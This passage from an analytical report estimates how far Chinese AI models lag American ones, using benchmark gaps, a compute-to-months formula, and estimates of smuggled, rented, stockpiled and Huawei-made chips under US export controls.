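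The comparison also depends on the word "available". In June the Commerce Department had placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had shut off access for everyone. Sacks cited recent American restrictions as a reason China seemed to be catching up so fast, according to eWeek's *A New, Cheaper Chinese AI Model Puts New Pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic*. If the comparison leaves out the two best American models because customers can't use them, the gap shrinks as a result of American policy, which doesn't show how good Chinese laboratories are.

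### How the figures compare with the tests

The autumn statements can be checked against Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July. On Epoch's index, K3 scored between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it. The gap grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model, so the last column of the table adds the time since K3's release.

| Speaker and date | Stated lead | Lead implied by Kimi K3's score |
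|---|---|---|
| Lee, 4 September | 6 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Sullivan, 5 October | About 6 months | 7 to 8 months |
| Wang, 12 November | 6 to 9 months | 8 to 9 months |
| Lee, 7 December | 6 to 12 months | 9 to 10 months |

These are good matches for figures that came without a method. Sullivan's is a little low, but it is about right if the gap is counted only to the day K3 came out. Lee's rose roughly as much as the passing of time would justify. 凤凰网's *李开复谈中美AI* (2026) reports that he gave the new range in an interview with the Japanese business paper Nikkei, where he also said that China invests less than a tenth as much in AI as the United States. The last row is the least certain, because Chinese laboratories had released newer models by early December. If one of those beat K3 by a clear margin, the true gap was shorter.

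Few of these speakers forecast a date, but Schmidt did so twice. In November 2017 he predicted that America's lead would continue "over the next five years" and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", as recorded in Techyes' *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017). He was right that the lead would last until November 2022, as no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024. His prediction that China would then catch up was too strong. By Epoch's rule, the gap shrank quickly, from 14 months in May 2024 to about five in April 2026, but it did not close.

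While he chaired the NSCAI, Schmidt also told a CBS News podcast that China would catch up in "a few years, not five years". The commission finished its work in 2021, so that time has now passed too. Whether he was right depends on the measure used. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Stanford University's conclusion in April 2026, which would make Schmidt nearly right. Two weeks later, CAISI estimated the American lead at eight months, and by that estimate he was wrong. Unless a forecast of "catching up" names a test in advance, both sides can claim to have been right.

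Sacks's January 2025 forecast has had mixed results. He expected American companies to take steps against distillation within a few months, which he thought would "definitely slow down some of these copycat models". Epoch's estimate of the gap, based on the scores available at the time, did grow to seven and a half months by December 2025. But if Anthropic's accusations of February 2026 are right, whatever steps the companies took had not stopped distillation, and by April the estimated gap had shrunk again.

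Others seem to have underestimated China. In June 2026 Axios reported, citing officials, that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". A month later Chan (2026) said in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* that many people had expected China to need months, if not more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos. After Kimi K3, he thought a match "might be around the corner".

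That last question was still open in early December, eight months after Mythos Preview launched. If scaling01's forecast of eleven months is correct, the people Kimi K3 surprised will turn out to have been about right.

### Two estimates from the Cold War

American intelligence has misjudged a rival's progress before. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. It tested one on 29 August 1949. Three weeks after the test, a CIA memorandum still gave the same two dates. Analysts could see little of the Soviet programme and reasoned largely from how much uranium they thought it had.

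The "missile gap" was an error in the other direction, because it overstated Soviet strength. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. A National Intelligence Estimate of June 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 50 to 100. By September, with better satellite photographs, a new estimate lowered the number to 10 to 25, and the United States was ahead. The Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles and bombers if the threat was large, had argued for higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

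Interested parties still produce estimates, and programmes can still be secret. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the Chinese may well "have things privately that are really, really good". But testers can download and run Kimi K3, whereas nobody in Washington could test a Soviet bomb, so a four-year error about China's released models is hard to imagine. Analysts judging models that a laboratory keeps to itself are closer to the position of those who were judging the Soviet bomb programme in 1949.

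## How is a shortage of computing power turned into a lag in time?

Test scores can show how far apart two models are only once both models exist. Analysts can count chips earlier, while a data centre is still being built, so some of them estimate the lead from computing power, or compute, instead of test scores.

Compute limits how large a model a developer can train and how many users it can serve. It also limits experiments, which take up most of the compute spending at AI laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined.

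Converting a tenfold gap in compute into months requires knowing how fast both countries' compute is growing, just as converting a gap in test scores requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

### From a ratio to a number of months

Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and compute in both countries grows by a factor of *g* every year. Methods also improve, so each year a given amount of compute achieves as much as *a* times that amount would have achieved the year before. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The conversion assumes two models trained with the same effective compute are equally capable. Suppose also that new methods reach the follower *d* months after the leader has them.

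If *t* is the time in years and the leader's effective compute is 1 at the start, then:

- the leader's effective compute is (*ga*)^*t*
- the follower's effective compute is (1/*R*) × *g*^*t* × *a*^(*t* − *d*/12)

The lag *L* is how many years ago the leader had the effective compute that the follower has now. Setting the follower's figure equal to (*ga*)^(*t* − *L*) and cancelling gives (*ga*)^*L* = *R* × *a*^(*d*/12). Taking logarithms gives the formula:

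*L* = (ln *R* + (*d*/12) ln *a*) / (ln *g* + ln *a*)

If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and methods improve threefold a year, then effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. It takes 10.6 months to grow tenfold, which is China's lag if both countries get new methods at the same time. If China gets them six months late, the lag is about 13 months. With a fivefold gap in compute and no delay in methods, it is about 7.4 months.

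Halving the gap in compute from tenfold to fivefold therefore shortens the lag by only 3.2 months, and halving it again would take off another 3.2. Errors in *R* therefore have a fairly small effect on the estimated lag. A delay in methods lengthens the lag by less than the delay itself, because methods account for less than half of the growth in effective compute.

The formula treats *R* as constant, which makes the backward-looking and forward-looking lags equal. If American compute grows faster than Chinese compute, *R* rises and the forward-looking lag is longer.

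### How much compute each country has

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that many American developers have used to train models.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that Chinese companies had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate included chips they had bought legally, smuggled, made at home or could rent abroad. Sales records cover the legal purchases and Chinese-made chips fairly well. For smuggled and rented chips, the newsletter ran simulations, repeatedly drawing plausible values for each unknown. It compared the total with a world total of about 20 million. If the United States had all the rest, it would have about six times as much as China, or between three and ten times across the 90% range.

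A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve the models it has, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing, so their agreement is some evidence for the figure. But the second estimate depends on some large guesses, including that Chinese businesses use AI through paid connections about 40% as much as American ones.

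An official figure provides another rough check on ChinaTalk's count, which is equivalent to 1.8 million H100s without the chips rented abroad. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech claiming 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, the format China had used to report an earlier total.

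Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of Chinese production to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, a ratio of about seven to one. This method counts chips by location, so it would miss the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is over a third of ChinaTalk's total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the electrical power of the chips that Chinese companies own and puts China's share at around 11%.

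Older comparisons counted known chip clusters. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, quotes Epoch's estimated shares of 70% for the United States and 15% for China, and reports a view from RAND, an American research organisation, that the advantage in clusters of high-performance chips could be as much as tenfold. These counts miss a lot. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's cluster data but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

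Smuggling is one of the largest unknowns. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The formula's lag differs by about three months between the two ends of that range.

The unit is also doubtful because it is based on peak speed, which is a poor guide to how well some chips perform. ChinaTalk's count treats Huawei's Ascend 910C as about five times as fast as Nvidia's H20, yet ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes the 910C as slightly worse than the H20 for training. Counting every 910C as an H20 would cut China's total by 400,000 units but add only about a month to the lag.

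Other estimates depend on American policy. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if Washington tightened Chinese access to American chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that selling China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer chips, would shrink the American advantage to less than four times. If other American chip companies sold comparable products too, China could have 1.1 times as much compute as the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those sales would also roughly double ChinaTalk's total.

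Estimates of how fast AI compute is growing depend on what is measured. Training compute for leading models has risen four- to fivefold a year, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a wiki that collects such figures. The world's total stock of AI compute has grown more slowly, by 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the compute of newly sold chips at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Leading laboratories have been able to grow faster than the total because most chips are still used for other purposes, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. They will have less room to do so as their share rises.

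For methods, the wiki repeats an older Epoch estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, close enough to the three used above. This table shows the lag in months for these inputs if both countries share methods at once:

| American compute relative to China's | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 3.3-fold | 4.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
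| 4 times (about the Institute for Progress figure if China gets B30A chips) | 8.3 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| 7 times (Epoch AI, since 2022) | 11.6 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 10 times (the upper figure that Tao reports from RAND) | 13.7 | 12.1 | 10.6 |

If methods arrive six months late, every lag in the table rises by 2.5 to 3.3 months. The rate of progress in methods affects the lag about as much as the other inputs do. Epoch's estimate for that rate is eight months, but the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14, which gives lags of 8 to 13 months in the middle cell of the table.

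Slower chip growth lengthens the lag even if China's share of the world's compute stays the same. With a sevenfold gap, a slowdown from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold growth adds 2.6 months, because a sevenfold increase then takes longer.

The middle row, the best guess for 2026, gives a lag of 9 to 12 months even with no delay in methods. That is longer than the eight months CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4, which is one of the longer lags testers measured in 2026.

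### Checking the formula against real models

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI therefore used almost 16 times as many. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and both companies have the same methods, the formula gives a lag of 12.7 months. Allowing for Kimi K2 Thinking's release three months after GPT-5 raises the lag to about 14 months.

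The measured lag was about half as long. On Epoch's index, the first American model that Kimi K2 Thinking failed to match was OpenAI's o3, released 6.7 months earlier. Counting forward from the release of GPT-5 gives a similar lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 after eight and a half months, and another Chinese model may have passed it sooner.

The method also overstates the lag for an earlier pair of models. DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth of the compute that Epoch guesses for OpenAI's o1, which implies a lag of 10.6 months, but the updated R1 came within half a point of the full o1 after a little over five months.

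The formula's estimate of the lag between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking would fall to seven months only if something made Moonshot's compute three and a half to five times as effective. Several factors could have done so.

Errors in the compute estimates could explain this, but they would have to be very large. Even the smaller of the two corrections would put GPT-5's training at about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly less than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which is two and a half years older.

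Moonshot may have better methods. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had concentrated on research and efficiency (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). But its methods would have to be more than a year ahead of OpenAI's to account for the whole difference. Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with little compute innovate faster. Companies with plenty of compute developed both the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) and reasoning models, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Some methods also bring larger gains in larger training runs, which would make the real lag longer than the formula estimates.

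Copying saves a follower the effort of discovering which methods work, but the follower still needs to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. A follower that learned a new method on the day of a rival's release would also need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

Distillation seems the most promising explanation, because it helps the follower far more than the leader. Epoch's essay guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several times over. It cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one of the reasons for that result, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Still, a saving of three and a half to five times is about the right size.

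Part of the error may also come from the measured lag. According to Epoch's essay, distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. If Kimi K2 Thinking was weaker than its scores suggest, the true lag was longer than seven months and the formula's error was smaller than it appears.

Training compute can be a very poor guide to how models rank. Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, that xAI's Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times as many as GPT-5, yet it scored 147.4 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150. Grok 4 used 119 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which the formula converts into a lag of 22 months, but their scores differ by only 2.4 points, which the frontier gains in about two months. Epoch thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. Applying the formula to single models assumes that both developers used their compute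 about equally well, which was plainly untrue here.

The formula may be more useful for predicting changes in the lag than for predicting its length. If distillation and other savings always make Chinese compute go *k* times as far, they take the same number of months off every estimate, so a change in *R* has the same effect whatever *k* is. At 3.3-fold growth, doubling China's compute shortens the lag by 3.6 months, whether it started at seven months or twelve. The predicted change would be wrong if *k* changed too, for example because American companies found a way to stop distillation. Epoch's essay offers a weak guess that the overall compute gap has changed little over time, and that this is why the capability gap has stayed fairly steady.

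### Too short of compute to reach the frontier?

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot, with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3 days later. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to...* describes the argument that followed. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, said that export controls and the huge American investment in data centres both rest on the assumption that compute determines capability. In her view a small laboratory with good taste in research can build a frontier model with much less compute, though it may not have enough chips to offer it to many users.

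Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, partly agreed. He said that a talented team and strong research had made up for much of the deficit, and that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain K3's results. If he is right, *k* includes a good deal of Moonshot's own work.

Read strictly, SemiAnalysis's sentence remained true, since K3 was still about four to six months behind in general capability. But it is a poor guide to the size of the gap, and a reader who took it to mean that Chinese models would stay a year behind would have been wrong within days.

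A calculation supports Somaia's point. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment, company disclosures and other evidence to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 40% of full speed, the whole site could train Kimi K2 Thinking in a day and a half and GPT-5 in under four weeks. Huawei's chips may well do worse in practice, but even at a third of that speed GPT-5 would take less than three months. China therefore has enough compute for one training run on the scale of those in 2025, but the shortage affects everything else developers want to do at the same time.

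The effect of the shortage is clearest in serving users. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reported that within 48 hours of K3's launch, requests had brought Moonshot's chips close to their limit, and the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. Publishing the model's weights partly relieves the shortage, because other companies can then run it on their own machines. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* presents this as a competitive advantage. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and does not fit on one of Nvidia's standard eight-chip B200 servers, so those companies also need a lot of hardware.

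The shortage persisted in October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company cut its price for developers by about a third, but subscribers complained that a few complex tasks used up most of their allowance. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes a single developer's test with two accounts, in which the old subscription bought 1.94 times as much use as the new one. China's daily use of AI models nearly quadrupled in the six months to June 2026, and Huxiu notes that research and customers compete for the same chips.

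Compute probably also affects how many things a model is good at. Epoch AI thinks a follower can save much more compute than usual if it pursues only a few narrow abilities, so a laboratory with little compute has good reason to concentrate on the work its customers want most, such as programming and office tasks. That would fit K3's results, which were close to the American frontier on agent tasks and much weaker on hacking and hard mathematics. It would also mean a lag measured on popular benchmarks understates the effect of the shortage.

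Defenders of the compute argument expect the shortage to matter most for the next generation of models. Anthropic argues that better methods get more out of compute but cannot replace it, so a laboratory with few chips that finds a better method falls behind again once its rivals adopt it. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. According to Epoch's essay, the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

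The supply of new chips also suggests that the American advantage may grow. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about 70% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. If the American advantage doubled from sevenfold to fourteenfold, the formula would add 3.6 months to the lag once the change showed up in finished models.

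## How much can stockpiled, smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips shorten the lead?

Chinese developers get much of their computing power from smuggled chips, which American export controls forbid, and from chips rented abroad, which the controls mostly allowed until November 2026. At the end of 2025 China had roughly two million H100-equivalents inside the country, about a third of them smuggled, and rented perhaps another million abroad. Losing both the smuggled and the rented chips would have lengthened China's lag by about four months, according to the formula that converts compute into time.

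### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. At the end of 2024 the US government extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

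In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had also halted H20 sales to China in April, but reversed that decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The reversal had little effect because China then restricted H20 imports.

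Something similar happened with the H200, a much stronger chip. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would approve H200 sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" by July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could have up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits to Chinese companies.

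Since 19 November 2026 the controls have also covered chips that Chinese companies use without owning or importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. Data centres that already provide this compute have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there will end up elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

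"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, they would take more than five months to train Kimi K2 Thinking. The limit is low enough to hinder training large models if Washington enforces it.

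Enforcement may depend on diplomacy. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one suspect company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In late November, The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that Beijing had not retaliated against the new rule and was waiting to see how strictly Washington applied it.

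### Chips, parts and machines bought in advance

Companies that expect a ban can buy chips early. By Epoch AI's count, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025. Together they provided as much compute as about 220,000 H100s, or a ninth of the compute inside China at the end of that year. Companies would have bought some of these chips without any threat of a ban, but the chips kept working after the ban.

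Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also stockpiled parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, which found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei used up much of its foreign stock in 2025, and in Epoch's model it uses the rest in 2026. The remaining Samsung memory and the memory smuggled in 2025 were enough for about 430,000 more 910Cs. Chinese factories will make enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's newest chips. The leftover foreign memory could therefore supply nearly as many chips as two years of Chinese HBM production at the 2026 rate.

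Unlike stockpiled chips, chipmaking machines bought before a rule takes effect can go on producing new chips for years. The controls limit how good those chips can be. SMIC, the foundry that makes most of Huawei's newer processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It fits about half as many transistors per unit area as TSMC, and Epoch expects that disadvantage to last through 2030. SMIC can still add capacity for less advanced chips if foreign suppliers sell it the equipment. Bills in Congress would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on such sales.

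### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). It extrapolated from known cases and from the number of sellers on the black market. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, but the share could have been between 1% and 40%.

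Epoch AI used two methods to reach its later estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate suppliers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000. It is mildly reassuring that the results are close, but both methods rely on guesses about unobserved smuggling. Epoch thinks investigators have detected about a quarter of the missing chips, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

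Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the missing chips in Epoch's records, and both were still allegations when Epoch published them in April 2026. In the first, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of using a front company to divert $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which is equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. In the second, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

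Customs records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That makes the low end of Epoch's range, 290,000 for all countries, look fairly safe.

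Smuggling also seems to have grown about as fast as the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch estimates smuggling at 480,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, three times its estimate for 2024. The H20 ban caused part of the rise by giving buyers a reason to turn to smugglers.

Prices suggest banned chips are still scarce in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, November 2026) describes financing papers seen by Bloomberg. According to the papers, Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips in the city of Qingyang for $64.8 million, about four and a half times the American rate. The servers' owner, whose website describes it as a drone distributor, had bought them from a seller of alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner.

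With eight chips each, the 32 servers would be equivalent to about 640 H100s, too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. They would be more useful for experiments or for serving customers.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting is probably the largest route and the hardest to measure. Before November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent banned chips abroad legally and in any quantity. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, if they track it at all. ChinaTalk's simulations produced a rough estimate of one million H100-equivalents.

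The best-known case is Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026, days after the model's release, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He said this broke American export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, though Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Huang disagreed with the accusation.

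Nine days after Kratsios made the claim, Chris McGuire said in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. He left out Kratsios's "likely". Kratsios published no evidence and did not say how many chips were involved, so the effect on the lag is unknown.

Moonshot would not have needed many chips. About 800 GB300s could train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking in two months at 40% of full speed. K3 is larger and probably needed several times as many, but even 5,000 would be a tiny share of the chips in South-East Asia. An estimate of China's total compute can therefore be roughly right even if it leaves out the chips that trained the country's best model.

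It is also unclear whether renting the chips would have been illegal. The new rule includes statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, but Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable. If the old rules allowed such rentals, K3 would be evidence more of a gap in the controls than of a failure to enforce them.

Moonshot expects that losing all its foreign compute would at least double the six months between its major releases. The measured lag just before a release could then be six months longer.

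### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025 and equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much as American companies.

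Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else at present. Epoch divides the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Two-thirds of the chips with HBM therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Chips with the slower memory are suited mainly to reading a user's prompt, because writing the answer requires the chip to fetch the model's weights again and again.

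Chinese HBM production is growing quickly. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, the computing Nvidia gets out of each gigabyte will rise from about three times Huawei's to nine times. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

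The other difficulty is yield, the share of manufactured dies that work. Defects are scattered over the silicon, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If a fraction *y* of dies with area *A* work, then about *y*^(*B*/*A*) of dies with area *B* will work. Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950, as it came to rely more on SMIC. If, for illustration, 30% of the larger dies worked, about 48% of the smaller ones would, though each would have less computing power.

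Forecasts of Chinese production have been too low before. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 chips that year, and Epoch now thinks Huawei made 800,000. The stock of foreign parts helps explain how Huawei exceeded its target, and it can't use those parts twice. Huawei's chips are also harder to train on. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using them delayed DeepSeek's next model.

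China's plentiful electricity helps it run large numbers of weak chips. Huawei links 384 of its chips in one system, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72. But electricity cannot make up for the chips that Huawei is unable to build because it lacks memory for them.

### From a stock of chips to months of delay

Export controls reduce the number of chips a country can add each year (the flow), but the chips it already has (the stock) go on working. A stockpile therefore delays the effect of the controls. The delay can be calculated from how fast the leading country's chip fleet is growing.

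Suppose Washington had closed every route at the end of 2025 and China had made no chips of its own afterwards. China would have had the two million H100-equivalents inside the country, including 660,000 smuggled ones. Without the smuggled chips it would have had 1.34 million, so they raise the total by a factor of about 1.5. If the American fleet grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate for the world's total stock since 2022, it grows by that factor in four months. The smuggled chips would therefore have delayed the effect of the controls by four months, since China would be as far behind in compute at the end of April 2026 as it would have been without them at the end of December 2025.

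In general, if the follower has compute *F*, including a stock *S*, and the leader's fleet grows by a factor of *g* a year, the delay in months is

12 × ln(*F*/(*F* − *S*)) / ln *g*.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Delay in the compute gap | Reduction in the lag between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s bought before the 2025 ban | 220,000 | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| Smuggled chips, low estimate | 290,000 | 2.0 months | 1.0 months |
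| Smuggled chips, median | 660,000 | 4.0 months | 2.1 months |
| Smuggled chips, high estimate | 1,600,000 | 7.9 months | 4.1 months |

The last column uses the compute-to-time formula with methods improving threefold a year. The lag shrinks by only about half the length of the delay because better methods keep making China's existing chips more useful. For the same reason, if China got no new chips at all, it would fall behind by about half a month every month.

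A fixed stock of chips also matters less over time. The H20s were about 1.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and would be about 0.3% a year later if world compute kept growing at the same rate. The smuggled chips shorten the lag by 2.1 months at the end of 2025, but by only 1.4 months once Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 are counted too. Old chips also cost more to run. Nvidia claims its newest generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the one before.

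To keep its lag from growing, China needs its supply of new chips to grow as fast as America's. It would have to add 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 for the chips inside the country to grow 3.3-fold. Huawei's production supplies about a fifth of that. If China had no other source, its lag would grow by a little over four months during the year. Smuggling, renting and imports therefore matter more for what they continue to supply than for what they have already supplied, and the November rule targets what is probably the largest of the three.

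### Judging the controls too early

A Chinese laboratory that released a model in 2025 or 2026 may have trained it on chips bought years earlier, on newer chips rented abroad, or on Huawei chips with many foreign parts. The controls had not yet cut off much of what Chinese developers were using, so a short lag in those years doesn't show that the controls have failed, though chip sellers tend to argue that it does.

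It also doesn't show that the controls will succeed. China could use the delay to build memory factories, and smugglers could find new routes. Defenders of the controls could also say "Wait until the stockpiles run out" every year, so the argument needs a date. According to Epoch, Huawei's foreign memory runs out in 2026. Data centres abroad have until February 2027 to get licences for their Chinese customers. Laboratories need several months to train a model, so the full effect should show in Chinese models from about the second half of 2027.

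If those models are still only four to six months behind even though China's share of the world's compute has fallen, the case for the controls will be much weaker. A longer lag would strengthen the case but would not prove that the controls caused the lag, because American companies are also trying to stop distillation.

### Whether to sell chips to China

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep depending on them, and that Huawei will lose customers it needs to improve. Nvidia also earns money it can spend on research, and the H20 shows that the sums are large. SemiAnalysis recounts that when Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also gave a diplomatic reason, saying the move was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths.

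The Institute for Progress replies that American sales would take little business from Huawei, which already cannot make enough chips for the Chinese market. The institute also expects Beijing to protect demand for Chinese chips by keeping American ones out of some uses. Beijing has since restricted the H20 and rationed the H200, which supports this reply. Because China does not accept all the chips on offer, sales may also help Chinese AI less than opponents of the sales fear.

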